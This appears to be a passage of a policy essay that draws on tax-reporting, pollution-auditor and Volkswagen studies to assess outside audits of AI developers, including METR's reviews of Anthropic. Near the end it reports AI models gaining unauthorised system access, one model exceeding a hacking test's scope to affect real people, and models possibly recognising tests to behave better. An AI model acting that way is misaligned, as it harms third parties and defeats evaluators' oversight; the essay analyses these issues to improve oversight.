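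Concentrating on fewer models is reasonable, but the American merger reform shows that raising the threshold can encourage the conduct that notification used to deter. The EU could reduce this risk by reserving the full duties for models above 10^26 FLOP and still requiring a short notification at 10^25, so that the AI Office would know which models it had chosen not to examine.

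## Before-and-after studies of automatic bank reporting

AI thresholds depend largely on figures that developers supply about themselves, whereas employers report most wages to the tax authority. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues measured how third-party reporting affects tax evasion. The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People had hidden about 0.2% of the income that a third party had reported and around 40% of their income from self-employment.

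This doesn't prove that third-party reports make people honest, since wages and business profits differ in other ways. A better test is to introduce such reports for income that didn't have them before. More than 100 countries have done this for foreign bank accounts since 2017. In Denmark, the wealth hidden from the tax authority fell by about 70%. In South Africa, taxpayers declared twice as much foreign income as before, but about half of all foreign income stayed undeclared.

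### Two reforms that achieved little

During the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the G20 group of large economies made tax havens sign treaties promising bank information on request. A tax authority had to suspect a particular person before it could make a request, but bank secrecy hid the evidence for such suspicions. Evaders could also move their money to a haven that had no treaty with their home country. Research, including Johannesen and Zucman's *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, found that the treaties had little effect on compliance.

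The EU Savings Directive tried something different. Under it, a group of cooperating havens deducted tax from the interest that their banks paid to EU residents. Suppose a French dentist has €1 million in one of these havens, earning €30,000 a year. If the account is in the dentist's name, the bank deducts the tax. If the dentist first transfers the account to a Panamanian shell company (a company with no real business), the owner on paper is no longer an EU resident, and the bank deducts nothing. Evaders widely used this method, according to Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel (2026), in *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?*

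### How automatic reporting works

Under automatic information exchange, countries send each other data on foreigners' bank accounts every year, without waiting for a request. The United States began with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010. It requires banks and other financial institutions around the world to report their American customers to the US tax authority.

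Congress had no direct power over most of these banks, but almost all hold American investments. If a bank refuses to take part, payers in the United States must withhold 30% of the American interest and dividends they owe it. A bank that receives $50 million a year in such payments would lose $15 million. If it earns $2 million a year from its American customers, it would do better to report them or close their accounts. Almost all financial institutions agreed to report.

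The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) extended the idea to other countries. The G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, and the OECD wrote the rules in 2014. The first countries exchanged data in 2017, and most others, including Switzerland, followed in 2018. 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

Each year a bank identifies the accounts that belong to foreign residents. It sends its own country's tax authority each owner's name, address and tax number, along with the account's balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales. That authority passes the information to the tax authority where the owner lives.

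If the account belongs to a company, the bank must decide whether the company is "active" or "passive". A company is passive if at least half of its income comes from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, or at least half of its assets are held to produce such income. The bank must find out who controls a passive company and report that person. The dentist's Panamanian company is passive, so France should now receive a report about the dentist. The bank doesn't have to identify the people behind an active company.

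The CRS has no withholding tax like FATCA's. Each country has to police its own banks, even though the revenue from honest reports goes to other governments.

### What happened to hidden Danish wealth

Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, linked the roughly 650,000 reports that Denmark received from foreign banks each year to Danes' tax returns, wealth and bank transfers. They looked for three responses among evaders, who could bring their money home, leave it abroad and start declaring it, or keep hiding it from an authority that could now see the account.

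To measure the first response, the researchers compared transfers to Denmark from recipients' own accounts in tax havens with transfers from accounts there that belonged to someone else, such as a foreign employer. The two kinds grew in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the G20's announcement in 2013, transfers from recipients' own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others. More than half of this increase came from the richest 0.1% of Danes. Transfers from countries that weren't tax havens showed no such divergence.

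Most of this money had probably been hidden. For every 100 kroner that people brought home, their reported wealth in Denmark rose by about 100 kroner, but their reported wealth abroad didn't fall. It should have fallen if they had been declaring the foreign account. After three years, they were also paying 2.2 kroner more in tax each year for every 100 kroner brought home.

Many other Danes left their money abroad and declared it. About 15,000 people reported foreign financial income in 2015, and almost 50,000 did in 2020. Reporting jumped in 2016 among people with accounts in countries that first sent data for that year, and in 2017 where the data began a year later. This timing makes it hard to attribute the change to a general trend towards honesty.

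The third response required audits. The Danish authority audited 543 people whose banks had reported more foreign income than they had declared. It chose almost all of the 100 people with the largest gaps, and a random sample of the rest. About 80% of the people with smaller gaps had under-reported their income, but only about 45% of those with the largest gaps had. The other large gaps mostly came from errors in the banks' reports, or from taxpayers entering income in the wrong place. So the authority can't simply bill everyone whose figures disagree with the bank's.

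Boas and colleagues estimated how much wealth Danes would have hidden without the reform, to work out how much evasion it had ended. In 2019, foreign banks reported 53 billion kroner that Danish households owned directly. The researchers added 11 billion for accounts that banks had failed to report and 13 billion that owners had brought home, for a total of about 77 billion. Danes would have declared about 47 billion of this anyway and hidden the other 30 billion kroner (nearly $5 billion).

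| What happened to the wealth that Danes would have hidden | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it home | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad and declared it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Owners didn't declare it, but the authority can now find it | 3.6 | 12% |
| It is still hidden | 7.3 | 24% |

Boas and colleagues round the first three shares to 40%, 20% and 10%, which gives their headline figure of about 70%. Most of the last 10% is a potential reduction, because the audits corrected only about 30% of the evasion that the reports had made visible. The fall is 67% when counting only wealth that owners or auditors have brought into compliance.

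The statistical uncertainty is larger than this difference, with a plausible range of 56% to 95%. The estimate of hidden wealth could also be wrong, but an independent method based on international investment statistics gave a similar figure of 27 billion kroner.

More seriously, the calculation covers only accounts that people own directly. Danes hold 46% of their reported offshore wealth through companies. Transfers from accounts that appear to belong to shell companies also surged after 2013, and audits of Danish holding companies found about as much evasion as the audits of individuals. Boas and colleagues therefore think compliance improved by a similar amount for both kinds of wealth, but they concede the evidence on companies is less complete.

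### Accounts that nobody reported

The Danish researchers also tested whether foreign banks were reporting all the accounts they should. They identified 20,383 people who had sent money to, or received it from, their own foreign account in both 2019 and 2020. These people must have had an account at the end of 2019, so the authority should have received a report about each of them, but it could match reports to only 48% of them.

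The authority missed some matches because it could link only 68% of all the reports it received to a particular person, often due to incomplete identifying details. If banks had reported everyone in the test, it should have found about 68% of them. It found 48%, a shortfall of (68 − 48) / 68, or about 30%. Banks therefore apparently failed to report close to 30% of these account holders, although those people held only about 17% of the group's foreign wealth.

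The people in this test weren't a random sample. Someone who regularly moves money through a Danish bank, which reports the transfers, may be a less careful evader than most. On the other hand, people may use an account more freely if they know the bank won't report it.

Boas and colleagues can't tell how many accounts were missing because banks broke the rules and how many because owners found loopholes. Inexperience may explain some of the failures, since reporting was better from countries whose banks already supply figures for their own customers' tax returns, and the estimated share of missing reports fell sharply after the first year.

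### Why South Africa gained less

South Africans declared about $200 million of foreign financial income a year before the reform. Johannesen and colleagues found that this doubled to about $400 million between 2015 and 2017 and then stayed there. But foreign banks' reports implied a total of about $800 million a year, so roughly half was still undeclared. That total includes an estimate of capital gains, which banks don't report directly, but the result was similar for interest and dividends alone.

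To measure the risk of not declaring this income, the researchers compared taxpayers of similar age and income who had similar foreign accounts. Those who had declared no foreign income were only about 1 percentage point more likely to have an audit correction than those who had declared theirs. The normal risk was about 10%. For the largest foreign incomes, the difference was nearly 5 points.

The risk rose so little because the authority tended to audit the wrong people. Taxpayers who declared no foreign income were about 5 percentage points less likely to be audited than those who declared some, but about 5 points more likely to receive a correction if they were audited. Declaring foreign income apparently made a return look complicated, which the authority took as a sign of risk.

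Rounded figures show how the two effects nearly cancel out. If the authority audits 50% of people who declare their foreign income and corrects 25% of those returns, it corrects 12.5% of the whole group. If it audits only 45% of non-reporters but corrects 30% of those returns, it corrects 13.5%. (The audits include simple desk checks, which is why the rates are so high.)

The basic deterrence calculation implies that raising the risk by 1 or even 5 percentage points shouldn't deter anyone who knows the odds. The people who began declaring probably greatly overestimated the risk. They also tended to have large foreign incomes, for which the risk had actually risen most.

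| | Denmark | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Reported wealth that the authority could match to a taxpayer | 72% | About 60% |
| People who began declaring foreign income | Mostly owners of small accounts | Mostly owners of large accounts |
| Money that owners brought home | 13.2 billion kroner | Not measured |
| Bank-reported foreign income still undeclared | At least 16% | About half |

Part of the contrast comes from what the two studies measured. Denmark's 70% includes money that left foreign accounts before the banks began to report, while the South African study didn't measure repatriation. The last row of the table is the fairest comparison, and Denmark still does much better there.

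Matching problems can't explain most of this gap, since Denmark's match rate was only moderately higher. Enforcement may explain more of it. From 2018, the Danish authority wrote to tell some people that it knew about their foreign accounts. In June 2018, 8% of those who received a letter corrected an earlier tax return, compared with less than 1% of similar people who didn't receive one. The authority didn't choose the recipients at random, so the letters may not have caused all of the difference.

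Johannesen and colleagues suggest that Denmark may also have pursued small accounts more strictly, and that many rich Danes had already closed their accounts. No one has tested how much each explanation matters.

Evidence from other rich countries is closer to Denmark's. Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* that the number of taxpayers in France reporting foreign financial income rose more than eightfold between 2012 and 2018. About 45,000 households disclosed some €32 billion through a programme that offered lower penalties and, in practice, protection from prosecution. But France was also prosecuting people named in the leaked HSBC files, so bank reporting may not be the only cause.

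Automatic exchange also prompted 107,000 taxpayers living in Switzerland to disclose 42.3 billion francs, according to Baselgia's *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*.

### Ways around the reports

Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, collected CRS totals from 26 countries and compared them with estimates of offshore wealth. The volume and quality of the reports had improved considerably. For the countries with the most detailed data, the reports covered between 38% and 93% of the estimated wealth, but the estimates are uncertain. In South Africa, for example, banks reported about twice as much wealth as an earlier estimate had suggested.

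Some of the missing wealth is in assets that banks don't report. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026), about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. Buying a house to keep money out of bank reports is avoidance, although hiding the rent from the tax authority would still be evasion. By January 2026, 50 countries had promised to exchange information on property and 75 on crypto-assets. The first exchanges are due in 2028, by which time owners will have had more than a decade to keep wealth in these assets unreported.

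People can also misdirect a report by buying a new citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000. If a customer persuades the bank that they live in the new country, the bank's report goes there instead of to their real home country. Parrinello cites research by Langenmayr and Zyska, who found that deposits in tax havens from countries selling citizenship rose by about 50% after the sales began.

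The United States is the largest country outside the CRS. It receives data under FATCA but gives much less in return, and its banks don't have to identify the beneficial owners behind company accounts. This matters most in Latin America, whose residents keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Godar and Vergara (2026) estimate in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that automatic exchange could cover 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but only 44% if accounts in the United States remain secret.

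Many poorer countries receive no reports because a country must be able to send data in order to receive it. According to the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, about a third of middle-income countries participate, and no low-income countries do.

Some evaders probably moved their money to places that hadn't joined automatic reporting. *Tackling tax evasion*, published in Economic Policy, describes such a shift in household deposits among the havens that publish detailed figures. The shift didn't appear in a larger set of havens that publish only broad totals, where business deposits could have hidden it.

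### Conditions for effective third-party reporting

Third-party reporting works best when the reporter gains nothing from a false report. A large bank usually has more to lose from a scandal than from losing one customer. But the CRS lets banks pass the duty to other firms. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) examined leaked records from an Isle of Man bank and found that the rules excused it from reporting 81% of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. The duty fell on smaller firms, such as investment funds and trust companies. Parrinello points out that customers control some of these firms, so those customers effectively report on themselves. An AI developer that trains models in its own data centre would also be reporting on itself, and a cloud provider that owns shares in a developer would have a reason to protect it.

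Reporting has to cover nearly everything, because owners can move their assets to places the rules leave out. A reporting duty on cloud providers in one country would miss training runs in other countries and in developers' own data centres. A developer could also split a run among several providers, so the authority would need to collect reports of computing use below the legal threshold and add them together.

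The reporter also needs to fear a penalty. An OECD review found that 36% of 101 jurisdictions fell at least partly short of their CRS commitments. Parrinello describes research in which strong enforcement by havens increased repatriation by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response. FATCA avoided this dependence on foreign governments by threatening the banks' own income. Because the United States controls exports of advanced chips, it could similarly threaten to cut off foreign cloud providers that refused to report, although the threat would weaken if they could buy good chips elsewhere.

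Reports are useful only if the authority can identify the owner. On average, countries that receive CRS reports can match about 80% of them. Companies are harder to trace than individuals, and Denmark and Britain could match only 60% of passive companies to their true owners. Some companies avoid having their owners reported by calling themselves active. Banks are supposed to check, but accepting the label saves work and keeps the customer. A cloud provider could likewise know which company pays for a training run without knowing which developer will own the model. Training runs also have no equivalent of a taxpayer number, so an authority would struggle to link reports from different providers.

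Finally, the authority has to use the reports. This should be easier in AI than in tax, because a regulator would receive reports on perhaps dozens of very large training runs a year and could investigate every discrepancy by hand.

Even perfect third-party reporting would verify only what the third party can see. A bank knows almost everything a tax authority needs to know about an account, including its balance and income. A cloud provider knows how much computation it sold a developer, but it usually doesn't know what the developer's safety tests found.

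## Field experiments on auditors and studies of intermittent monitoring

An AI company's safety test results usually stay inside the company, so someone has to go in to check them. In most industries, the company chooses and pays the auditor who does this. Economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the honesty of such auditors in an experiment that used a different arrangement at about half the factories. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

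### Gujarat's auditors

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the air and waste water. The plants hired the auditors themselves. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

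Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants that appeared to need a third-party audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

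Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors were inventing readings that were below the limit but not low enough to look suspicious.

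| All pollutants | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants researchers assigned to it than at the other plants it audited.

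Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because truthful audits exposed them to the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was below half the limit.

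The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine because the same plants had a record of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but nobody randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding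 with the auditors.

Some evidence from China suggests that random assignment isn't enough. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examined a reform that assigned firms to run cities' pollution monitors, regardless of the cities' characteristics. Cities could still buy other services from the same firms. The reform affected these purchases where officials were young enough to be promoted, but not where they were 58 or older. Recorded pollution dropped around the time a city signed such a contract. The drop could be real if the contracts paid for cleaner air, but the link with promotion makes it more likely that the firms lowered the readings as a favour.

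### Pollution on unmonitored days

An honest auditor can still get a false result if the subject knows when the measurement will happen. Many American air monitors run one day in six, on a public schedule. Suppose a factory emits 30 units of pollution on each unmonitored day and 18 on each monitored one, and the limit is an average of 20. The factory appears to comply because the monitor records 18, but its true average is (5 × 30 + 18) / 6 = 28.

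Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite images to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, by roughly 1.6% on average. Weekday traffic can't explain the gap, because monitoring followed a six-day cycle and so fell on each day of the week in turn. The gap was largest when pollution was high and a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions in pollution.

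The average gap is small, but it is measured over whole areas, including many sources that never adjusted to the monitoring schedule. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association. Satellites can't show what any particular factory did.

The people running a monitor sometimes have a reason to turn it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Tests of more than 1,300 monitors across the country found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

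One remedy is to monitor all the time. China introduced real-time air monitors, and *Informed Enforcement* found that they increased enforcement against local firms, improved its targeting and reduced pollution. A cheaper remedy is to keep sampling one day in six but choose the day at random. The factory in the example would then have to cut its emissions every day to keep the recorded average under 20.

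### How Volkswagen passed its tests

American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed speed pattern that every carmaker knew. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised these tests, partly by detecting that the steering wheel wasn't moving. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

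Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work and expected it to show that American diesels were clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed emissions tests in the California regulator's laboratory.

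The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but the regulator's new tests showed the problem remained. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, of which the American criminal fine of $2.8 billion was less than a tenth. But the company had avoided detection for six years, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it.

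### What AI rules say about outside assessors

These cases suggest asking of any AI audit who chooses and pays the auditor, whether the audited party can foresee the test, and who checks the auditor.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, doesn't require an outside audit either.

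The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer still chooses the evaluator, but the AI Act separately allows the European Commission to appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, a power neither American law provides.

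### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented outside assessments so far are voluntary. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published two major reviews of Anthropic based on very different access.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developer did not intend. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

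The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that the company had left out of its public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR got much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they still didn't have unrestricted access to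 internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

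A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A companion review shows why private access is still valuable. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might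 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's estimate of 1.97, described as "not yet 2", resembles the Gujarat readings just below the limit. But one figure can't show a pattern, and Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

### Three questions about METR's work

| | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Can the subject foresee the test? | Who checks the auditor? |
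|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Yes | The regulator, but rarely |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers choose at random; a central fund pays | Audits yes, rechecks no | Engineering colleges |
| American diesel tests | The carmaker ran most tests | Yes | Regulators repeated some, under the same conditions |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic grants access; METR takes no fee | Yes | Outsiders can't see most of the key evidence |

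METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for money. It took no payment for the November study, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

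This dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence. But a nonprofit whose donors value candour may be much harder to influence than a commercial auditor, and the six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors will choose those auditors themselves.

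A veto is also a problem because a company can block reviews that outsiders don't know exist. If assessors write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block two of the critical ones, the public sees two critical reviews out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%. The November terms were better in one respect, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

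Anthropic knew when METR was coming and largely controlled what METR could examine. Partway through the November study, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. This shows that the company could remove a question from the study, but not that it was hiding a bad result, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Letting assessors pick past days at random and examine the original logs would make it harder for the company to limit a study in this way, as long as it couldn't alter the logs.

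Preparing for a review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and found three. While assembling records for METR, it found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

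AI also creates a version of the Volkswagen problem that doesn't require a dishonest company, because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved them or they had noticed the test.

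Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software used in the fraud, so some of them knew about it. If a model learned during training to recognise tests, there might be no one who knew and could report it. The closest equivalent of the road test is to compare a model's behaviour in evaluations with its behaviour in ordinary use.

No independent assessor has rechecked METR's November findings. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is an argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a second assessor bound to secrecy. The UK institute, for example, could repeat a random fifth of the analyses. This would work well for facts such as training compute or benchmark scores, but less well for a judgement that risk is "low", on which two competent assessors could honestly disagree. Paying assessors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would therefore make sense only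 for the facts.

### Should companies choose their own assessors?

One argument for letting companies choose their assessors is that few people have the skills to assess a frontier model, and a regulator might assign someone who doesn't. Companies could also choose assessors who already know their systems, which would save time.

Companies also have a good security argument against giving outsiders access to a model or its training methods, because each outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

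Voluntary arrangements are also faster. METR could start work without waiting for Congress to decide whether to place government evaluators inside AI companies.

These are reasons to restrict who can be an assessor, but they don't require the company to make the final choice. The auditors in Gujarat all came from the regulator's certified list. An AI regulator could likewise approve a few assessors for skill and security, then assign one to each developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI assessor surely would. With only three or four qualified assessors, a developer could often guess whom it would get, but it couldn't dismiss an assessor for a critical report.

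Funding should be a small obstacle. If five developers each had a yearly turnover of €20 billion, a 0.05% levy would raise €50 million a year for a central fund. The regulator would also need to limit other business between assessors and developers, including job offers. Otherwise, the favours suspected in China could recur in another form.

Speed is the best reason to keep voluntary reviews for now, since the alternative in the United States is often no outside review. But voluntary reviews cover only the companies that agree to them, and those companies can withdraw when the findings become inconvenient.

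## Evidence on enforcement staff and budgets

A government that doesn't want to rely on voluntary reviews has to pay for its own inspectors. Economists have estimated how much tax auditors bring in for each dollar spent on them, and found that audits of the rich paid for themselves many times over. The United States recently enlarged its tax enforcement staff by about a third and then cut it by slightly more. The extra staff achieved much less, at least at first, with the most complicated taxpayers, who most resemble AI developers.

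### Most of the return comes later

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used the IRS's internal accounts to compare what audits cost with what they raised. An extra $1 spent auditing people in the top tenth by income returned more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

Most of the money an audit raises arrives after the audit is over. Using randomly selected audits, Boning and colleagues found that audited people paid more tax in later years, and that this extra tax was at least three times what the audit itself had raised. Each $1 spent auditing people in the top tenth by income therefore brings in roughly $3 at first and $9 later. For people below the median, it brings in about $1.25 and then $3.75. The ratio of later to initial revenue is similar at every income level, so audits of the rich return more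 because they raise more to begin with. The 2023 version of the paper put the initial return at $2.17 for the average audit and $6.30 for audits of the top 0.1%.

An extra audit also costs less than an average one. Suppose an audit costs $5,000 on average, of which $2,000 is overhead such as offices, computers and managers. Cancelling one audit then saves only $3,000. The researchers could measure this because the number of audits fell by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014. The cancelled audits would have raised about as much as the others, but cancelling them saved less than the average cost.

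The $12 estimate assumes that people whom the IRS audits on suspicion will respond as randomly chosen people did. It also assumes that new audits would resemble the ones the IRS stopped doing, which experienced staff would have carried out. A sudden hiring drive might do worse. But the estimate counts only the later behaviour of people who were audited, so it leaves out anyone else who became more honest for fear of being audited.

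### The American hiring drive and the cuts

In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $79.4 billion in extra funding over several years, partly to audit more rich people and large businesses. By March 2026 Congress had taken back $53.4 billion, according to *Snapshot* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. TIGTA's August 2026 report, *Trends in Compliance Activities Through Fiscal Year 2025*, tracks IRS enforcement, and Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) gives the main figures. The US federal fiscal year ends on 30 September.

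| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting known debts | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1 billion | $98.7 billion | $93.8 billion |
| Extra tax that auditors proposed | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
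| Audits started of people with incomes above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |

By 10 January 2026 the staff had fallen further, to 17,517.

IRS audit revenue rose 41% when staff grew and fell 35% when staff shrank, but the timing makes it hard to attribute these changes to staffing. A complex audit can take years, so much of the revenue in fiscal 2024 must have come from audits that began before the new auditors arrived. The audits that the IRS didn't start in 2025 would mostly have raised money later. The 35% fall is also measured from an unusually good year. After the fall, audit revenue was only 8% lower than in fiscal 2023, when staffing was about the same as at the end of fiscal 2025.

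The cuts disrupted the work immediately. Officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed told TIGTA that they had stopped opening new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because they didn't know what staff they would have. TIGTA expects the full effects to become clearer over time.

*The IRS slashed its staff*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, says the revenue lost from the cuts outweighs the savings. A rough calculation supports this. If each of the 7,605 lost audit and collection jobs cost $150,000 a year, the government would save about $1.1 billion a year. Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion, so the cuts lose money even if they caused only a third of the fall. The cuts saved less than $1.1 billion in fiscal 2025 because thousands of departing employees stayed on the payroll until 30 September.

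In fiscal 2024, during the hiring drive that preceded the cuts, staff grew by 35%, but auditors proposed 9% less extra tax than the year before, and the IRS started only about a third as many partnership audits. TIGTA attributes the drop in partnership audits to a reorganisation, shifting staff and training delays, followed in 2025 by the job cuts. New auditors can't take on a complicated partnership in their first months, and experienced auditors have to stop auditing to train them.

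The IRS also lost experienced staff in 2025. About 33% of revenue agents, who audit people's and companies' financial records, had left by January 2026, along with 40% of all employees aged 55 or over, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). The IRS then moved 1,173 employees to its taxpayer service unit for the filing season. More than half of them held senior grades, and many went to jobs answering taxpayers' questions.

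### Can better targeting replace auditors?

The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told Congress in 2026 that the agency was using technology to choose its audits more efficiently. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue had risen 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*).

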